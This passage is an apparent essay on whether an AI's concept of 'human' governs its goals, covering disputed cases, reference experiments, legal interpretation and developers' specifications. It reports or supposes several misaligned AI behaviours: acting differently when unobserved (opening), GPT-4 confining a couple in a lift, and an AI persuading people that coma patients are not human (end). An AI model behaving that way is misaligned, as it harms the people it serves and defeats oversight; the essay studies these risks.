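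With such tools, researchers could change a model's representation of whether anyone is watching and see whether its treatment of people changed. If its treatment of people stayed the same across many kinds of situations, and after further training on unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence that the model's goals use its concept of a person. If the model began to neglect people as soon as it represented itself as unobserved, a good concept and a perfect test score would be little reason to trust it. Many models would probably fall between these two cases.

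Knowing why training produced one goal and not the other would also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. A method like this might show whether rewards were strengthening each robot's concern for people or for approval before the difference appeared in an emergency.

How fully a concept must govern an AI's goals depends on what designers want from the AI. Carlsmith thinks a system that only has to follow instructions safely does not need exactly the right motives. It needs to refuse options such as seizing power or resisting shutdown, and it could do so using rather strange concepts if they worked in the situations it actually met. He compares such a system to image classifiers, which people find reliable enough to use even though some altered pictures fool them. By that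 standard, a rescue robot would have to go back for the person under the coats even when nobody would ever know, but it could do its job without a settled view about emulated brains.

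## Who settles the disputed cases of "human"

If a rescue robot were ordered to bring every human out of a burning data centre that ran emulated brains, it would need to decide whether the emulated brains count as human. A sharper camera would not help it decide, and it isn't obvious that there is a correct answer.

### Terri Schiavo and the ancient Greeks

Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Magical Categories* with the case of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who suffered severe brain damage in 1990. Her husband and her parents fought each other in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube, and she died in 2005 after doctors removed it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never work out from them whether ending Schiavo's life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so people sorting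 the living from the dead never had to think about what matters in such a case, and their labels can't reflect it.

This goes further than his point that many concepts fit the same examples. In the three-pixel example, the designer had a rule in mind that already covered the unlabelled images. The Greek labellers may have had no rule that covered Schiavo. If so, even an AI that could read their minds would find no answer about whether she counts as human.

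But Americans in 2005 had also learned the words "alive" and "murder" mostly from ordinary cases. They reached their views by arguing about suffering, recovery and what Schiavo would have wanted, and a language model trained on text about medicine and ethics could produce similar arguments. People who had heard all the arguments still disagreed, but not about whether Schiavo was human, so a perfect detector of *Homo sapiens* would have classified her correctly without helping the court decide.

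### If "human" names a species

The biological meaning of "human" is the one, among those that fit the street photographs, most likely to give an answer that someone could look up. If "human" refers to a species as "water" refers to H2O, anyone who calls an emulated brain human is misapplying the word, even if their ethical views are sound. On this reading, an accurate classifier agrees with the biological facts, including those that ordinary speakers cannot check.

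Biology leaves some cases of "human" open. Jylkkä accepts that members of a species, unlike samples of water, may not share a single hidden nature. Cats might share a line of descent, a type of genome and a physical make-up, and speakers or their experts have some freedom to choose which of these makes something a cat. Until they choose, the reference of "cat" is partly undetermined. The choice would matter for "human" if a laboratory built a person around a synthetic human genome, because this person would have the genome without the descent. *Externalism without Essentialism* goes further and rejects Kripke's hidden essences, which it says fit poorly with how scientists classify things. It argues that without such essences, externalism cannot support Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth.

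The species view can also lead a robot to follow an order in a way its designers would regret. In a burning fertility clinic, a robot told to save as many humans as possible might carry out a freezer with 500 embryos and leave the receptionist behind, and by that view it would have applied the category "human" correctly.

### Robot cats and the catoblepas

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people use natural kind words as the species view requires. Devitt and Porter (2021) review the messy results in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*. In 1996 Braisby and colleagues asked people about cases such as one in which Tibby, a cat, turns out to be a robot controlled from Mars. Only 58 per cent of responses in one experiment, and 76 per cent in another, fitted the theory of Kripke and Putnam. Some participants gave the same verdict on two conflicting statements, that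 Tibby is a cat but not a mammal and that Tibby is a robot and not a cat.

One explanation is that such words have two senses. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe ran four experiments on the Twin Earth liquid. People tended to agree that it is water in one sense, and also that in another sense it is ultimately not truly water at all. Yet in a 2009 experiment by Jylkkä and colleagues, only 17 per cent of people chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". Perhaps people accept either sense when asked about it but seldom think of the word as ambiguous. In everyday cases they have no reason to, because both senses apply to the same things, as all the meanings of "human" did in the street photographs.

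The setting matters too. According to Devitt and Porter, Tobia and colleagues found in 2020 that people relied more on superficial properties in a legal context and more on hidden structure in a scientific one. If "human" works the same way, people might judge a lifelike android differently depending on whether they read the robot's order as a regulation or in biological terms.

Devitt and Porter hoped that a better test would vindicate Kripke and Putnam. They told participants about medieval researchers who described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with a scaly back and poisonous breath. No animal ever fit this description, but the researchers had been looking at wildebeest. Participants then wrote their own sentences using the word. If the word's causal history determines what it refers to, catoblepas are wildebeest and still live in Africa. If the description determines it, catoblepas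 never existed.

The results supported both theories, and participants contradicted one another and themselves. Devitt and Porter concluded that no single theory fits all words for natural kinds, and that experiments like theirs are faulty because people are not competent with unfamiliar words or in fantastical stories. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as tests of "cat", but it is less reassuring about "human", since the cases that worry an AI's designers are fantastical too. If people have no settled competence with the word in those cases, studying how they use it will not reveal what it covers.

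### If "human" means a being whose interests count

Designers who forbid an AI to injure humans probably care less about taxonomy than about which beings the AI could wrong. On the moral view, finding the boundary of "human" takes ethics. There may still be a right answer, but everybody could be mistaken about it. If an Athenian slave-owner had labelled 10,000 examples according to whose interests he thought counted, an AI that matched every label would have learned his mistake about slaves.

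Moral theories also disagree about whether extending a word to a new case changes its meaning. Noh (2023), in *Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI*, compares "you should not harm children" with "you should not harm dogs". A utilitarian means the same thing by "should not harm" in both, because children and dogs can both suffer. A Kantian thinks cruelty to a dog violates only a duty to oneself to cultivate a good character, and so uses the phrase to express a different concept in the second sentence. If someone says we should not harm an emulated brain, an AI would have to know which concept the speaker meant.

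Everyday talk may be a poor guide to who counts as human. Noh reviews experiments on how people describe robots and argues that when people say a robot should not be harmed, they are expressing empathy, not a belief that it has a right to protection. An AI that took such remarks literally could protect robots that nobody seriously regards as persons.

### If the word is unsettled

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that general words in legal rules have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt". *Closing the Loop* (2026), which is about AI that learns to reason about law, repeats his example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Research into the word "vehicle" won't settle these cases, so somebody has to decide them by considering what the rule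 is for.

If "human" is like this, emulated brains are in the penumbra, and including them would be a decision about how to use the word from now on. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) thinks AI models already face the same task as judges. When past cases support several rules equally well, a judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle, and gives reasons that guide later judges. Caputo also quotes Hart's explanation that lawmakers cannot settle everything beforehand because they are partly ignorant of the facts that will arise and their aims are partly indeterminate. Better classifiers and predictions reduce the ignorance but don't make the aims more determinate, and designers who have never thought about emulated brains may not yet have an aim that covers them.

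Some disputes might never end. *Metis AI* (2026) applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, such as justice and art, whose correct use people dispute permanently and legitimately. It argues that AI cannot handle such concepts because it needs working definitions. That was true of older programs, but a language model can discuss justice without a definition, as people do. It may still have trouble when it has to act while people disagree.

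Treating the boundary of "human" as a decision is dangerous because governments have often decided that some group of people did not fully count. Under Hart's distinction, those people belong to the core of "human", so their status was never open to a ruling, but someone still has to say where the core ends.

### What a perfect classifier could add

The disputed cases come out differently on each view, and a classifier can contribute something to every one of them.

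| Case | "Human" names a species | "Human" means a being whose interests count | The word is unsettled at its edges | What an accurate classifier could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannequin | Not human | Not human | Settled: not human | That it is a mannequin |
| Corpse | Human, though dead | Depends on whether the dead have interests | Partly settled by law and custom | That the person is dead |
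| Embryo | Human | Depends on when interests begin | Needs a decision | Its species and age |
| Patient in a permanent coma | Human | Depends on whether interests outlast awareness | Settled that the patient is human, but not what follows | How much brain activity remains |
| Emulated brain | Not human | Depends on whether it is conscious and whether that is enough | Needs a decision | How closely it behaves like the original person |

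The kinds of facts in the last column sometimes end a dispute. If a family agrees that awareness is what matters and disagrees only about whether the patient is aware, a reliable detector of awareness would settle the question. It would not help a family that agrees about the patient's condition but disagrees about whether to continue treatment.

### Values as people report them and values after reflection

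A similar disagreement ran through the comments on Barnett's argument that GPT-4 had made values easier to specify. One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the others meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations. Yudkowsky and his colleagues meant something closer to what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

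The commenter accepted that GPT-4 could supply reported values, but argued that finding idealised values would take new moral concepts and arguments. The commenter thought this would be about as hard as inventing new science, which was far beyond GPT-4, and also doubted that the idea of idealised values was coherent.

Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky's full ambition required more than an ordinary person's judgement, but he thought that an AI built for a limited task needs much less. By his account, Yudkowsky had recommended building such AIs first, and as late as 2015 still expected difficulty conveying what "cure cancer" covers, such as not killing the patients. Barnett saw GPT-4 as substantial progress on that. His view seems right for rescuing people from most fires, but a limited task can still raise disputed cases. An AI looking for a cure for cancer might soon have to decide whether to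 experiment on embryos.

The newer models are far better at hard reasoning than GPT-4, which weakens the commenter's point about difficulty. But people still could not check a model's account of their idealised values as they can check a proof. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules because success is objective, and ethics, where, the company writes, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

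The choice of standard changes which classifier is accurate. Suppose a test has 95 cases on which everyone agrees and five on which people split 60 to 40. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen person's answers 98 per cent of the time on average, and no classifier can do better. One that gives the minority's answer on the five disputed cases will score 97 per cent. But if the standard is what people would judge after reflection, and reflection would lead everyone to the minority's view, the second classifier makes no mistakes and the first gets five cases wrong.

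If the disputed cases have yet to be decided, they have no correct labels, and leaving them out of the test would be more honest than scoring them. Designers could still assess how an AI reasons about them. *Closing the Loop* suggests that even where the law doesn't settle the verdict, a program could check that an argument addresses every required factor.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, does not define "human". It tells models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. By default, a model should assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". If the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. A model working as an agent should also try to avoid irreversible harm.

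This caution lets the robot in the data centre act without a theory of personhood. Destroying an emulated brain might be irreversible, so the robot should save the servers if it can do so with little burden on anyone else. But caution isn't enough to decide between the servers and a cleaner if the robot has time to save only one. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its most fundamental principles conflict, which is sensible for a chatbot but in a fire would mean losing both the servers and the cleaner.

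OpenAI defers mainly to what people intend. Designers could go further and defer to ordinary meaning, by writing that "human" means whatever people mean by it. Putnam refers to elms in the same way, relying on other speakers' use of the word because he can't tell elms from beeches himself. Designers then don't have to choose between the biological and moral readings, or write a definition that might wrongly include something like a plucked fowl. If the ordinary word "human" has a definite reference, the word in the order has the same one.

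Putnam can ask a botanist, but nobody has comparable authority over whether an emulated brain is human. If the ordinary meaning of "human" is unsettled in that case, so is any order that relies on it. Even where the meaning is clear enough, the AI still has to apply it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 was told that it was operating a lift under Asimov's laws. It had heard from passengers that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut them in the lift to keep them safe, then later let them out because it judged that keeping them there could do more harm than good. It easily recognised the couple as human, but the law did not specify which harm to prevent.

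He and colleagues also asked five open models whether real chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because if each model independently departed from the usual answer only 13 per cent of the time, at least one of the five would do so in about half of all cases. The evidence of disagreement is stronger for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, on which the models failed to agree in more than 85 per cent of cases.

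The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, such as narrowly, broadly, or by one of ten more specific principles that judges use. This generally reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the principles had an effect. Consistency is useful, but it does not make a verdict right, since five models that all read "human" narrowly would agree that the emulated brains can be allowed to burn.

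Courts supplement such principles with appeals and binding precedents, and He and colleagues point out that AI training has no equivalent. There have been some experiments in letting the public choose an AI's rules. In one that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed rules and cast more than 38,000 votes. Some of the proposals contradicted one another, and the developers had to filter them. A similar vote could settle how an AI should treat emulated brains, at least for a time, though it is unclear why Americans should decide for everyone.

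### Specifications that go out of date

Whoever decides, the decision may not last. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world, partly because AI changes the world that the statement describes. For example, developers might train an AI to value transparency when that means explaining itself clearly. If the AI later learns to give clear explanations unrelated to how it reached its answers, "transparency" could mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones. The original training did not distinguish the two because nobody had needed to. Something similar could happen to "consent" if people approve whatever an AI suggests because it has cultivated their trust.

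"Human" could divide in the same way once someone builds an emulated brain. Spizzirri thinks collecting more human preferences would not help, because people would express them in the old vocabulary. That is too pessimistic, since people notice such divisions and invent words for them, as Spizzirri does with transparency.

Spizzirri objects to specifications that nobody revises, and OpenAI does revise its own. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a living document that changes as the company finds new cases to cover. But each model is supposed to follow only the version it was trained on, so its specification stays fixed until OpenAI retrains or replaces it. This matters little for a chatbot that will be replaced in a few months, but more for a robot that stays in service for 20 years.

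An order that defers to the ordinary meaning of "human", even as it changes, would keep up with the language. But an AI that talks to millions of people can change how they use a word. If its goal is to protect humans, it could make its task easier by persuading people that patients in a coma do not count as human. Hibbard's first machine would have had a similar incentive to alter people. Designers could remove the incentive to influence usage by tying the word to what people meant by it on a particular date, but the AI would then have to rely on whatever people had thought about emulated brains before any existed.
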